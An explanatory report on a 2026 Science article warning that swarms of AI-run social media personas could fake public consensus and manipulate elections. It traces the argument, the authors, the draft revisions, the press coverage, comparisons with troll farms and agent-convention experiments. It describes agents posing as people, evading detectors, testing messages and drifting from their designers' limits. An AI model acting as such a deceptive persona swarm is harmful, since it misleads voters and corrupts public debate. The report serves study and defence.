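# The January 2026 Science warning that swarms of AI personas could manipulate elections

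## What does the paper claim?

Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and 20 colleagues published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* in *Science* on 22 January 2026 (volume 391, issue 6783, pages 354–357). They argue that a single operator could run thousands of AI-controlled social media accounts, each posing as a person with their own history and way of talking. Acting together, these accounts could make a political view look far more popular than it is, which the authors think would harm elections and public debate.

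The article is a Policy Forum, a short piece in which researchers discuss what science means for public policy and may argue for a position. *Engaging policy in science writing*, by Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts, quotes the publisher's instructions to contributors: "Opinion is acceptable but other views should be acknowledged." Outside experts review many of these pieces before publication. Ruhl and colleagues read all 220 that *Science* ran from 2011 to 2015 and checked whether each one took a clear position, named who should act and specified what they should do. Just under 27% did all three, while about 40% took no position. The swarm article does all three. It calls on platforms to deploy swarm detectors, on AI laboratories to submit their models to standard tests of persuasive power, and on governments to launch an "AI Influence Observatory" that would publish data on incidents.

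Schroeder and colleagues draw their evidence from earlier work, which they cite in fifteen references, and collected no new data. The rest of the article is inference about what would happen if someone combined the techniques from that work.

### The terms

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to change what a population believes or does. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported banning a cluster of accounts from Russia whose users were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. Such operations are common. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has reported taking down more than 200 covert networks since 2017, though that total also includes cyber-espionage and groups that gang up on other users.

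A bot is a social media account that software runs, and a botnet is a set of bots under one operator. The terms are used loosely, and Schroeder and colleagues call the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation a "human-driven botnet", although people did the work. Platforms cover both cases with the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which means accounts that hide who runs them and act together to mislead others. Under Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, fake accounts must be central to the operation. *Old Meets New in Online Influence*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, explains that the violation is the deceptive use of fake accounts. Fifty fake residents posting crime figures to swing a local vote would therefore break such a rule even if the figures were accurate, while a real resident posting a false figure under her own name would not, though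 she might break other rules.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can write and converse. By itself, it answers a prompt and stops. An AI agent is an LLM connected to memory and to tools, such as a browser or a social media account, so that it can plan and act over many steps. A persona is the invented person whom an account presents to the world. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper about Africa, describes how an operator can give a persona a name, face, clothing, accent, regional references, religious symbols and political memories, chosen so that members of a community take the persona for one of their own.

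An AI swarm, in the sense of the *Science* article, is a malicious set of agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate towards shared goals, adapt to reactions and need little human oversight, on one platform or several. Plenty of AI propaganda falls outside this. In their paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues exclude a mere flood of AI-written posts, and also fake accounts that repost central messages on a fixed schedule. People who use a chatbot to help them manage several accounts do not necessarily amount to a swarm either. (In 2026 "AI swarm" also came to mean a team of agents that hacks computer systems, as in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* (2026), which is a different matter.)

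### The argument, step by step

Schroeder and colleagues start with the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, which seems to have achieved little. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its political material, and researchers who later studied the campaign detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues do not attribute this entirely to technical shortcomings, and they note that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust. But they conclude that human operators are expensive and slow, and can test only so many versions of a message. AI could lift those limits. However, the campaign may have failed for another reason, such as voters being hard to persuade, which cheaper labour would not change.

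The first step in the argument is that LLMs write convincing text cheaply. The authors cite work in which readers rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than falsehoods written by people, and laboratory studies in which LLMs shifted deep-seated beliefs. They also cite research on a state-backed propaganda campaign. Schroeder and colleagues' paper on Africa summarises that research as finding that the campaign's operators published more articles after adopting AI, and that a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. Open-source models make similar tools available to many more people. This is the best-supported part of the case, though the findings concern single texts and conversations and do not measure a whole campaign's effect on an electorate.

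If an LLM wrote each post without a record of earlier ones, its persona would have no past, and regular readers might notice. An agent with a memory could keep the persona's job and opinions consistent and return to an argument from last month. An agent that could also plan could spend weeks talking about football in a local group before bringing up an election.

The authors then write that one adversary could operate thousands of personas, schedule their posts and change the framing of a story across all of them. Each agent would adapt to the people around it and occasionally synchronise with a central node. In an essay for general readers, *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, three of the authors, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, compare a swarm to a "coordinated social organism" and earlier botnets to a megaphone. The *Science* authors expect a swarm to find receptive communities,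 vary its style and timing to evade detection software, test enormous numbers of messages and stay in place for long periods.

This step is a forecast, though researchers had demonstrated some of the pieces separately. In *AI swarms could fake public consensus*, from City St George's, Andrea Baronchelli, one of the paper's 22 authors, points to earlier work in which AI agents developed shared conventions with no central control. But settling on a convention in a study doesn't show that agents can carry a covert campaign through a real election while platforms try to remove them.

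The article's argument depends on its fourth step, the claim that a group of this kind could fake agreement. The authors call the result a synthetic consensus, the false appearance that many independent people think the same thing. It would work through social proof, the tendency to treat what others seem to think as evidence of what is true or normal. That habit is sensible as long as the others made up their minds separately, because independent errors tend to cancel out. This is also why the pooled guess of a crowd can beat an expert's. A reader who cannot see that one operator runs a hundred personas will take them for a hundred people, even though they add no independent judgement.

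Baronchelli describes this as a move "from persuasion to the manipulation of perceived social norms". This means no post in the campaign has to be false, or even very persuasive. Someone might dismiss every comment in a thread and still leave with a wrong idea of how many neighbours hold the view. The authors worry especially about agreement that seems to cross party lines. A swarm could spread the same narrative in communities that rarely talk to each other, which would look to an observer like a bipartisan grassroots movement.

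The authors then describe several harms to democracy. The first is fabricated consensus, which deprives public debate of the independent judgements that make it worth having and lets operators steer it almost unseen. The others range from mass harassment that drives critics out of public life to, in the extreme case, a loss of faith in electoral commissions and courts so deep that postponing an election begins to look acceptable.

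The authors locate the deceit in the accounts, so they propose that defenders look for accounts that coordinate in statistically improbable ways and for evidence of where accounts come from, without judging whether individual posts are true. Platforms and governments then don't have to rule on what is true. The authors call professional fact-checkers remarkably accurate, but they want a test that people can accept without first agreeing on the facts. They acknowledge that this test is difficult to apply because genuine grassroots movements also coordinate, often in sudden bursts.

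The authors also want to change platforms' financial incentives. Fake accounts inflate the engagement figures from which platforms earn revenue, and users won't leave in protest at sophisticated bots they can't recognise. The authors therefore have little faith in voluntary promises and prefer measures that cost companies money when they fail to act. They aim to make swarms more expensive to run and more likely to be detected, but do not expect to stop them all. They also doubt that politicians will be eager to help, because domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of manipulative material. A government could also use a badly drafted rule against platforms it dislikes.

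### How sure the authors are

Schroeder and colleagues introduce the harms as "conditional claims that may materialize". The conditions are that recommendation systems, advertising markets and moderation practices reward coordinated messages of doubtful origin, and that business models put engagement ahead of authenticity. These conditions narrow the claim less than they might seem to, because the authors also say that such business models are dominant among today's social media platforms.

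They also say that the ultimate impact of swarms is "not predetermined". It will depend on how companies design platforms, what markets reward, and what news organisations and politicians do. Some trends already work against swarms. The public is growing more sceptical of unverified content, and the authors see renewed interest in accountable journalism. Some people are moving to smaller online communities or relying more on verified outlets.

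The authors see drawbacks as well as gains in these trends. A private group may offer better conversation and more safety, but its members may meet fewer opposing views, and moderation comes under private control. If readers retreat to established media, democracy might lose ordinary voices or gain reliable ones, depending on how open and varied those media are. Platforms have a commercial reason to intervene before users give up on them, but the authors expect companies to tolerate a level of manipulation that keeps engagement high rather than try to eliminate it.

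The authors say that they distinguish documented trends from projections, and they refer readers to the supplementary materials on this point. In the article itself, the verbs often show which is which. The authors use the past or present tense for what has happened. Deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and a pro-Kremlin network known as "Pravda" has copied articles across hundreds of websites, apparently to reach the automated crawlers that gather text for LLMs. Neither example shows a swarm as the authors define one. They use "could" or "may" for the more dramatic possibilities, such as agents that form their own "societies" or run millions of small experiments on users.

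The claims do not always sort cleanly. In the opening paragraph the authors write, unconditionally, that swarms "are capable of coordinating autonomously" and that "they threaten democracy". Later they state without qualification that citizens update their opinions "according to peer norms more than evidence", a large claim about human psychology that the whole mechanism depends on. The first page alone suggests a firmer prediction than the full four pages do.

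In a 2025 draft of the article, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues used even firmer wording. They called malicious swarms "an imminent development" and demanded urgent action before such systems became "fully entrenched". Neither phrase appears in the published text.

In the October 2026 paper on Africa, Schroeder, Kunst and a different group of co-authors write that there is "currently no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and credible accounts, and AI supplying volume and translation. Their central claim, as they now put it, is that the component technologies are converging and that it is becoming easier for governments and others to try such operations.

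## Who wrote it, and how did the warning spread?

### The authors

The *Science* article has 22 authors, who work in psychology, computer science, network research, political science and several other fields. The first author, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, is a research scientist at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, where he uses large datasets and simulations to study coordinated influence. The last author, Jonas Kunst, is a professor of communication at BI Norwegian Business School. Schroeder and Kunst contributed equally. The second author is Meeyoung Cha of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum. The other 19 are listed alphabetically, so their order does not reflect how much each contributed.

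Psychologists form the largest group, with seven authors listing a psychology department among their affiliations. They include Gordon Pennycook and David Rand at Cornell and Sander van der Linden at Cambridge, who study why people believe misinformation and how to counter it. Other authors study how behaviour spreads through networks, including Baronchelli, Nicholas Christakis at Yale and Filippo Menczer at Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media. The computer scientists include Dawn Song at Berkeley and Kevin Leyton-Brown at the University of British Columbia (UBC). Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, are also authors. Those two have long held very different views of where AI is heading, so the warning doesn't seem to depend on one view of the technology.

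Two authors come from places that influence campaigns have targeted. Maria Ressa, a journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, runs the news site Rappler in the Philippines. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister and now has a post at its foreign ministry.

At least one of the authors co-wrote seven of the article's fifteen references, including the work on LLMs changing people's beliefs, on AI agents developing shared conventions and on spotting coordinated accounts. Citing their own work is normal for specialists, but it means the group is partly judging the importance of its own findings. Other researchers supplied the evidence on Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign and on the state-backed propaganda operation that adopted AI.

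The Guardian called the authors a "global consortium", and the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), on a website of the University of Agder in Norway, repeated the phrase. There is no sign of a formal body. In the printed article, Schroeder and colleagues list their separate employers and one contact address, and mention no joint organisation or shared grant. The press release from City St George's, University of London, lists "twenty further academic institutions". The number is right, but the twenty include Rappler and Taiwan's foreign ministry, which are not academic institutions.

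### Declared interests

Two authors declared outside interests. Ressa is chief executive and co-founder of Rappler and founded The Nerve, a data forensics and research consultancy. Such a firm could gain work if governments and platforms acted on the article's calls for more investigation of covert campaigns. However, her business interests are unlikely to explain the main argument or most of the proposals, which already appeared in an early draft that does not name her.

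Leyton-Brown is a consultant to AI21 Labs, which develops LLMs. He is also an affiliate of Auctionomics, which designs auctions, and an adviser to OneChronos, a securities trading company. Only his AI21 Labs role has an obvious connection to the subject. An AI developer would probably have to pay for some of the persuasion tests that the authors recommend, so this role would, if anything, give him a reason to oppose the proposals.

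The academics also have a stake, though not of a kind that researchers normally declare. They openly ask platforms to give independent researchers access to data, and ask governments and technology firms to fund independent measurement of misuse. Several of them would be well placed to use both the data and the funding.

The authors also disclosed that they used Grammarly, OpenAI's o3 model and Anthropic's Claude to improve the language of the manuscript.

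### From draft to publication

The group posted its first draft online in May 2025, eight months before *Science* published the article. They kept the title but rewrote much of the text. The table compares the published article with an early draft signed by 21 people, everyone in the group except Ressa.

| Subject | Early draft | *Science*, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How citizens form opinions | From what their peers seem to think, "not evidence" | From peer norms "more than evidence" |
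| How fast a false majority could appear | Within days | No time given |
| Who steers the swarm | People at first, with agents adapting in limited ways | Agents, with minimal human oversight |
| AI agents that answer propaganda | A necessary part of a proactive defence | "Perhaps the most perilous countermeasure" |
| The AI Influence Observatory | Backed by the United Nations | A distributed network of academic groups, non-governmental organisations and multilateral institutions |

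Most of the changes made the warning more conditional. In the draft, Schroeder and colleagues blamed human labour, blunt messages and slow iteration for the limited reach of Russia's 2016 campaign, and wrote that LLMs "remove those caps". In *Science* they claim only that AI can help overcome such limits. They also wrote in the draft that platforms and regulators had to have continuous detection, simulation and defensive AI working before swarm technology became widely available. They dropped this deadline from the *Science* version and added a long passage on why politicians and companies might refuse to act, and another on how governments could abuse the new powers.

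The most striking change between the draft and the published article concerns defensive AI. In the draft, the authors wanted AI agents to spread "pro-democratic counter-narratives" under human supervision, and their main worry was that too many such messages would drown out real people. By January, they also worried that a government could use the same agents to suppress dissent or promote itself. In the published article, they would allow the agents only with independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as a manipulative campaign.

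But the authors also removed some caution from the draft. They cut an acknowledgment that field experiments had found "modest, if any" shifts in attitudes, and a statement that human operators would still steer swarms in the near term. Schroeder and Kunst returned to the latter view in their October 2026 paper on Africa. Both passages would have helped readers of *Science* judge how far off the danger was. The authors may have cut them to save space, because they also reduced the references from more than 50 to 15.

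The older wording still circulates through City St George's online repository, which offers the 21-author draft as a free copy of the article. The file has the *Science* citation on its cover and a note calling it the accepted version, so readers could easily quote its demands for "urgent action" or a UN-backed observatory as the published position.

### The press releases

Several of the authors' institutions issued press releases about the article. CASA, a cybersecurity research centre in Bochum, called its release *AI swarms could fake public consensus and quietly distort democracy*, almost the same headline that City St George's used. The Max Planck Society's release, *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, also contrasts the swarms with "copy-paste bots". The institutions evidently worked from a common text, so someone who read all three releases would have seen the same account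 of the article each time.

These releases mostly stay close to the article. All three headlines use "could" and, like the article, focus on faked public agreement. The one slip is in the Max Planck summary, which describes the defence as detecting "statistically unlikely consensus". The authors want to detect unlikely *coordination*, since real people often agree in large numbers.

Some university coverage used stronger language than the *Science* paper. UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026) stayed fairly close to the original. A week after publication, UBC Science's more alarming *AI swarms could hijack democracy—without anyone noticing* (2026) said in its first sentence that AI personas "could be the next big threat to democracy". At Harvard, where co-author Amit Goldenberg works, the Digital Data Design Institute's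 *The New Influence War* carried the subtitle "How AI Could Hack Democracy". "Hijack" and "hack" imply taking control, whereas the *Science* paper describes only possible damage.

### Publication day

The Guardian and WIRED both ran stories on 22 January 2026, the day the *Science* article appeared. Robert Booth interviewed Schroeder and Kunst for the Guardian's *Experts warn of threat to democracy from ‘AI bot swarms’* (2026). Its subtitle tied the danger to the 2028 US presidential election, although the *Science* article refers only to "upcoming elections".

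Some of the Guardian's account also differed from the *Science* article on remedies. In the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory's summary of that account, the experts call for "swarm scanners", which correspond to the detectors in the article. They also call for mandatory watermarking, which builds a signal into content to identify it as AI-made. But in *Science* the authors ask for watermarks only on messages from defensive AI agents. They had included watermarking among their general safeguards for AI models in the early draft, and may still have had it in mind when they spoke to reporters.

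David Gilbert wrote the other story, WIRED's *AI-Powered Disinformation Swarms Are Coming for Democracy* (2026). It went further than the Guardian's and raised the prospect of the end of democracy. The *Science* article doesn't go that far. Its most extreme scenario is a public that accepts a postponed election, and the authors write only that this "may" happen.

WIRED's subtitle described AI-driven disinformation as "virtually impossible to detect". The Science authors do expect swarms to escape tools built to catch identical messages, but their leading recommendation is continuous detection, which would make little sense if detection were nearly impossible.

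Some of the dramatic language came from the authors. The article's subtitle refers to "a new frontier in information warfare", and Kunst told WIRED that "we are moving into a new phase of informational warfare". The data visualisation blog FlowingData repeated Kunst's remark two weeks later in *Disinformation swarms* (2026).

Outside experts mostly supported the warning. In WIRED, Nina Jankowicz, who briefly led a US government board on disinformation in 2022, compared the prospect to a far more powerful version of Russia's troll farms. She also called it "the future this paper imagines", a more careful description than WIRED's headline. The AI researcher Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, the computer scientist Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork and the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik also took the danger seriously. Inga Trauthig, who studies propaganda, had doubts. Because the supporters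 know the technology or the history of influence campaigns well, their reactions make the scenario harder to dismiss as technically naive. But they were commenting on the paper and had no new evidence that anyone was running a swarm or that one would work.

### The essay and the later coverage

Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst published their essay in Marcus's newsletter, with links to a preprint and to the WIRED story. Writing without *Science*'s editors, they were more certain. In the journal, the authors write that "AI-supported election interference is no longer hypothetical", and then give examples of deepfakes and fabricated news outlets. In the essay, Marcus and colleagues apply similar wording to swarms, writing "This is not hypothetical" directly after describing "today's swarms, now emerging".

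The first example Marcus and colleagues give is a Russia-linked bot farm of 968 accounts on X, which the US Department of Justice said in 2024 it had disrupted. The operators used AI, but Marcus and colleagues do not show that the accounts coordinated and adapted with little human help, as the *Science* definition requires. The example supports the claim that governments are trying to automate influence operations, but it doesn't establish that swarms already exist.

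The three authors also promised more from the defences than the 22 authors in *Science*, who state that they are not aiming for foolproof prevention. The three hope for a system in which it becomes "technically impossible" to build a large fake crowd without being caught, and in which exposing one bot brings down its whole network. Their essay does say that "None of this guarantees safety", but this caveat comes before these hopes and does little to temper them.

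Some coverage then presented the essay and the article to readers as if they were one text. In *Malicious AI swarms could hijack democracy and may even go unnoticed*, on the science news site The Debrief, Newton quotes the essay's lines about an operator speaking "through thousands of masks" and about "the rise of synthetic consensus". She credits the second line to "the authors" and then turns directly to the *Science* article. Neither line appears in the journal, and 19 of the article's 22 authors did not sign the essay.

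By February, the British newspaper The Observer had put the forecast in the present tense with the headline *AI swarms are mass producing credible misinformation* (2026). In the column itself, the writer reports that the *Science* authors describe a "scenario" and uses the future tense for what LLMs and agents will make possible. Someone who saw only the headline would have thought that swarms were already operating, which the article does not claim and Schroeder and Kunst's October paper contradicts.

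The warning was still getting coverage months later, from the technology site Futurism in April 2026 and the Norwegian science news site forskning.no in July.

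## How would an AI swarm differ from earlier botnets?

Whether anyone is already running an AI swarm depends on the definition. Schroeder and colleagues define one in *Science* as a system that maintains lasting identities with a memory of past actions, pursues shared goals while varying tone and content, adapts in real time to people and platforms, runs with minimal human oversight, and can operate on several platforms.

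According to the Science paper, older coordinated campaigns differed from AI swarms in relying on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts to make platforms' algorithms show their material to more people. That description fits botnets, but the posts in Russia's 2016 campaign were written by people, who can improvise, so swarms also need to be compared with human operations.

### Botnets and troll farms

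Most of the bots that people could buy before LLMs were crude. Assenmacher et al. (2020) surveyed what was on sale online before Germany's 2017 parliamentary election, along with free code posted up to June 2019. Of about 1,100 products, 20% were for liking or sharing posts and 14% were for following accounts or supplying fake followers. Only 2% were advertised as "intelligent" in any way, and a few of those turned out to be tutorials or random comments. Of 45,018 free code projects, 134 mentioned AI techniques. Sixteen of these used neural networks to generate text, and the samples were full of errors. Governments may have had better software, but the survey gives a good idea of what bots were usually like.

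A troll farm is an office of people paid to post under false names. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, describes one in detail, though its claims are allegations. Prosecutors say the agency employed hundreds of people and had more than 80 working on its US project by July 2016. Writers worked day and night shifts to match American time zones and had lists of American holidays. Managers tracked likes, comments and reposts, and used some accounts to promote others. Reviewers checked that posts looked authentic and told writers how to improve. In September 2016 one reviewer complained that a Facebook group called "Secured Borders" was not criticising Hillary Clinton enough.

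The table compares a typical botnet and a troll farm with a swarm as the *Science* authors imagine it.

| Part of the definition | Scripted botnet | Troll farm | AI swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity and memory | A profile, but usually no memory of conversations | Staff keep the persona's story straight | Each agent stores its persona's history |
| Shared goal, varied tone | The same few messages, copied or shuffled | Writers vary the message by hand | Agents vary it for each persona and audience |
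| Real-time adaptation | None until someone changes the script | Quick in a single conversation, slow across the campaign | Quick in both |
| Minimal human oversight | Yes, as long as nothing has to change | No: it needs writers, reviewers and managers | Yes: people set the goal and step in occasionally |
| Several platforms | Usually separate software for each | Yes | Yes, if the agents have accounts and tools |

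By the prosecutors' account, the Internet Research Agency already had most of these properties. One of its Twitter personas, a fake branch of the Tennessee Republican Party, attracted more than 100,000 followers. Its staff worked on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, and adjusted their posts in response to metrics. It most clearly lacked independence from human labour. A botnet has that independence but few of the other properties, so a swarm would be new in combining a botnet's low labour costs with a troll farm's flexibility. Operators had already tried cruder versions of this, such as the "hybrid" accounts that Assenmacher and his co-authors describe, which were controlled partly by people and partly by software.

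### Five advances and what they depend on

Schroeder and colleagues name five advances that would make such a combination possible, starting with coordination. Botnets depend on commands from an operator, and troll farms depend on a manager to change the plan. Agents in a swarm would respond to events themselves between occasional synchronisations, so nobody would have to approve each change. They would still need some way to share information and stay on task. The authors suggest that agents might one day form loosely governed "societies" with their own norms, and then abandon the limits their designers had set. They present this mainly as a difficulty for defenders, who would have no chain of command to trace, but it would also be a problem for the operator, who would be paying for a campaign that might drift from its message. The simulated influence campaign that Olejnik, Dong and colleagues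 (2026) built in *IO Factory* was more hierarchical, with a manager that gave the agents private guidance. Three of the *Science* authors, Schroeder, Cha and Kunst, worked on that system.

Agents could also map who is connected to whom, find communities that might be receptive and tailor appeals to their beliefs. Human operators did this slowly. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, two Internet Research Agency employees travelled through nine US states in June 2014 to gather intelligence. Two years later, a real activist in Texas told staff posing as Americans to concentrate on "purple states", where either party might win. Software could collect much of this information faster, but only if it could get the data, and platforms have some control over access. Assenmacher and his co-authors found that fewer new Twitter bot projects appeared after Twitter made it harder for developers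 to register applications in 2018.

Entering a community also takes local knowledge. In their October 2026 paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues point out that a model may write grammatical sentences in a language without being able to persuade the people who speak it. They cite evaluations in which models performed much worse in African languages than in English. An operator could hire local people or switch to a more widely used language, but hiring would bring back some of the labour that a swarm is supposed to save.

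The third advance is human-like mimicry. Copy-and-paste bots can be detected because their accounts behave too similarly. Agents with realistic photographs, local slang and irregular posting times would be harder to spot, as long as each persona stayed believable. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested part of this by having four small models write 11,520 replies to 180 Reddit discussions, using eight political personas. A version of one of the four, Qwen3-30B, then scored how well each reply fitted its persona, so it was partly scoring its own replies. The personas stayed very stable, and their design mattered more than the choice of model.

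Olejnik also found two problems for an operator. The stability could be a warning sign, because a real person may be less consistent from one topic to the next. And when the models answered a counter-argument, their replies became more ideological and more often extreme, which would not suit a persona meant to be a moderate neighbour. The experiment used single replies and no human judges, so it doesn't establish that a persona could fool people for months.

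Self-optimisation, the fourth advance, would speed up the message testing that troll farms did by hand. An operator shows people two versions of a message, keeps the one that gets the better response and repeats the process. Schroeder and colleagues think swarms might run millions of these small tests, but they add the condition "with sufficient signals". In their early draft, they wrote more bluntly that self-optimising swarms could not improve without measurable feedback.

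This condition is hard to meet. Suppose 10% of the people who see one version of a post reply to it, and 12% reply to another version. To tell the two apart reliably, a tester would have to show each version to about 3,800 people (assuming the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). Better test designs can reduce that number, and large differences are easier to detect, but a swarm can't learn much from a thread with only a few readers. The likes and replies that platforms show may also be the wrong signal, because the operator wants votes, and a swarm that learned to maximise replies might do so just by annoying its opponents.

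The last advance is constant presence. Human operators sleep, resign and get tired of arguing, whereas agents could stay in a community for years. The *Science* authors think this could gradually change how a community talks and even how it sees itself. A scripted botnet can also post all night, but an agent could hold a conversation and refer back to it months later. However, a platform can end a persona's long history by banning one account, and a persona that is always present may still have no audience. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik and colleagues account for this by letting a post change a simulated person's views only if that person encounters it.

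### One referendum, three campaigns

Imagine a town of 40,000 people that is about to vote on whether to sell its water company. A firm that hopes to buy the company decides to campaign secretly for a yes vote.

If the firm uses a botnet, 500 accounts post a few slogans about lower bills and like one another's posts. The slogans may rise in local feeds for a day or two. If a resident asks one of the accounts which street it lives on, it either doesn't reply or repeats the slogan. When the council publishes a report saying that bills would go up, the accounts keep promising lower bills until someone rewrites the script.

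A troll farm would handle both situations better. The firm might employ twenty people to run five personas each, and the employee who plays a retired plumber could look at a map and name a street. The morning after the council's report, a supervisor would tell everyone to stop discussing bills and talk about burst pipes. But the firm has to pay twenty salaries, the plumber stops posting when the employee goes home, and the next employee to play him may forget that he has a daughter.

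With a swarm, one or two people would set the goal and several hundred AI personas would pursue it, without anyone at the firm writing the posts. Some personas would have joined groups about football or schools months earlier and hardly mentioned water. Soon after the report appeared, a persona posing as a plumber would admit that bills might rise and complain about the pipes. In another group, one posing as a young mother would ask whether the council can be trusted with its own figures. The agents would track which points people repeated, and other personas would begin to raise them.

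The town would also be a difficult place for a swarm to work. Comparing the two posts in the earlier example would take about 7,600 people, so the town would have enough residents for only five such tests if each person saw one message. Many residents know one another, and someone would eventually point out that no one remembers the plumber. A national campaign would offer more people to test messages on and more places where strangers are normal, but the swarm would also have to compete with far more real voices.

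### The October 2026 definition

In their paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues revised the definition so that researchers could test whether a real operation fits it. They define a malicious swarm by five dimensions:

- Multiplicity means that there are several agents or personas, not one system producing text.
- Coordination means that the agents' actions serve a shared campaign objective, even if the personas seem independent.
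- Persistence means that the agents keep an identity, a memory or an assigned role over time.
- Adaptation means that they change their behaviour in response to users, platforms, opposing messages or events.
- Collective agency means that the system can divide up tasks, share information and revise its tactics with less continuous human direction than a conventional operation needs.

An operation can have more or less of each feature, which makes the new definition looser than the January one in some respects. It requires "some degree" of autonomy, while the *Science* definition requires minimal human oversight, and it no longer mentions the ability to work on several platforms. The authors also say that scale is not the defining feature, so a dozen agents could qualify as a swarm.

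The paper also arranges AI-assisted operations on a ladder with four levels:

1. In AI-assisted content production, people use a model to write, translate or vary messages. The water firm might ask a chatbot for ten versions of a leaflet.
2. Coordinated synthetic personas have distinct identities and push the same line, but people still largely direct them.
3. In adaptive multi-agent campaigning, agents respond to engagement, change their messages or targets, and coordinate across accounts with less supervision. The imagined swarm in the water referendum belongs here.
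4. Goal-revising malicious swarms can also change their intermediate objectives and reassign tasks as they go. They might decide that opponents of the sale will never change their minds, and try to discourage them from voting instead.

Only the top level has "swarm" in its name, but an operation at the third level can also qualify as a swarm, because the authors say that a swarm does not have to revise its goals. They describe the top level as speculative.

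The boundary between the second and third levels is the hardest to apply because it depends on who is making the decisions. If a hundred personas change their argument on the same afternoon, they may have adapted by themselves, or a person may have sent them new instructions. The authors warn against treating coordination as proof of autonomy, or varied messages as proof that a system is reasoning about a goal. They suggest that researchers look for signs of human editing and watch how accounts divide work after a platform intervenes.

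### A difference of kind or of degree?

In the WIRED passage that FlowingData reproduced, Kunst says new technology has made the "classic bot approach outdated", which suggests that swarms are something new. Nina Jankowicz compares them with Russia's troll farms, which suggests a stronger version of something old. They can both be right because Kunst is comparing swarms with earlier bots rather than with troll farms.

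The paper on Africa rightly calls swarms a "qualitative leap" beyond traditional botnets. A scripted bot cannot sensibly answer a question that its author did not foresee, no matter how many copies are running, but an LLM agent often can, even when working alone.

An AI swarm looks like less of a leap when compared with a troll farm. With enough employees, a troll farm could do everything that the imagined swarm does in the water referendum. The *Science* paper comes close to conceding this when it says that swarms could achieve effects that human-intensive operations cannot match "in speed or cost", since both are matters of degree.

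A large enough fall in cost can still make new things possible. If one employee can run ten convincing personas, a campaign with ten thousand personas needs a thousand employees plus supervisors, any of whom might talk to a journalist. Olejnik and colleagues write that human operators could coordinate but could not easily pose as many different ordinary people for long periods. If fake agreement works by making readers think that many separate people hold a view, cheap AI personas might let an operator fake a majority in hundreds of communities at once, which few organisations could afford to do with staff.

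It is uncertain how much cheaper a swarm would be. Prosecutors said the Internet Research Agency's wider project had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million in September 2016, but that also covered work aimed at audiences in Russia and other countries. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge in the paper on Africa that experiments with cheap AI-written posts do not show what a complete campaign would cost. The operator would still have to obtain accounts, keep them from being banned and perhaps pay for local advice.

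The fourth level of the ladder is more plausibly different in kind from a troll farm, because agents would choose some of the campaign's aims as well as its words. Below that level, the history of troll farms is still relevant evidence. Researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, even though its operators already had lasting personas, several platforms and a system for learning from feedback. Anyone who expects a swarm to do much better has to explain why more or faster personas would make the difference.

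## Can AI agents coordinate a campaign by themselves?

A swarm would be much cheaper than a troll farm only if its agents could replace the managers as well as the writers. In simulations, agents can do much of the managers' work. Groups of them settle on shared habits without a leader, and agents that can identify their allies start to promote one another. It is much less clear whether such a group could win over real people, because the audiences in the simulated campaigns were also software.

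### Agreement without a leader

The *Science* article cites an experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), reported in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They repeatedly paired up 24 copies of an LLM at random. Each agent in a pair picked a letter from a list of ten, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five rounds, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. The whole population still converged on one letter, by about the fifteenth round for three of the four models and later for the weakest. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

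This happened because agents almost always repeated a letter that had just matched and dropped one that had not, so a letter that got slightly ahead tended to stay ahead. A group could also favour a letter for which single agents had shown no preference. An operator therefore couldn't predict a swarm's behaviour by testing one agent. Testing a small group might also mislead, since *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that outcomes change with the number of agents and become predictable only above a certain size.

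Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always gave a rival one. With enough of these agents, the whole group switched. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already established. In an experiment with people, it was about 25%. A follow-up paper, *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), found that a committed minority could sometimes overcome strong resistance by moving the group to an intermediate choice first, though few such routes saved effort.

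These takeovers are weak evidence that AI agents could coordinate a campaign or sway voters. The added agents did not plan together. Each repeated one letter, which a scripted bot could do. The agents they converted earned points only by matching and had no reason to care which letter won. Voters usually have reasons to prefer one candidate, and they gain little by agreeing with a stranger.

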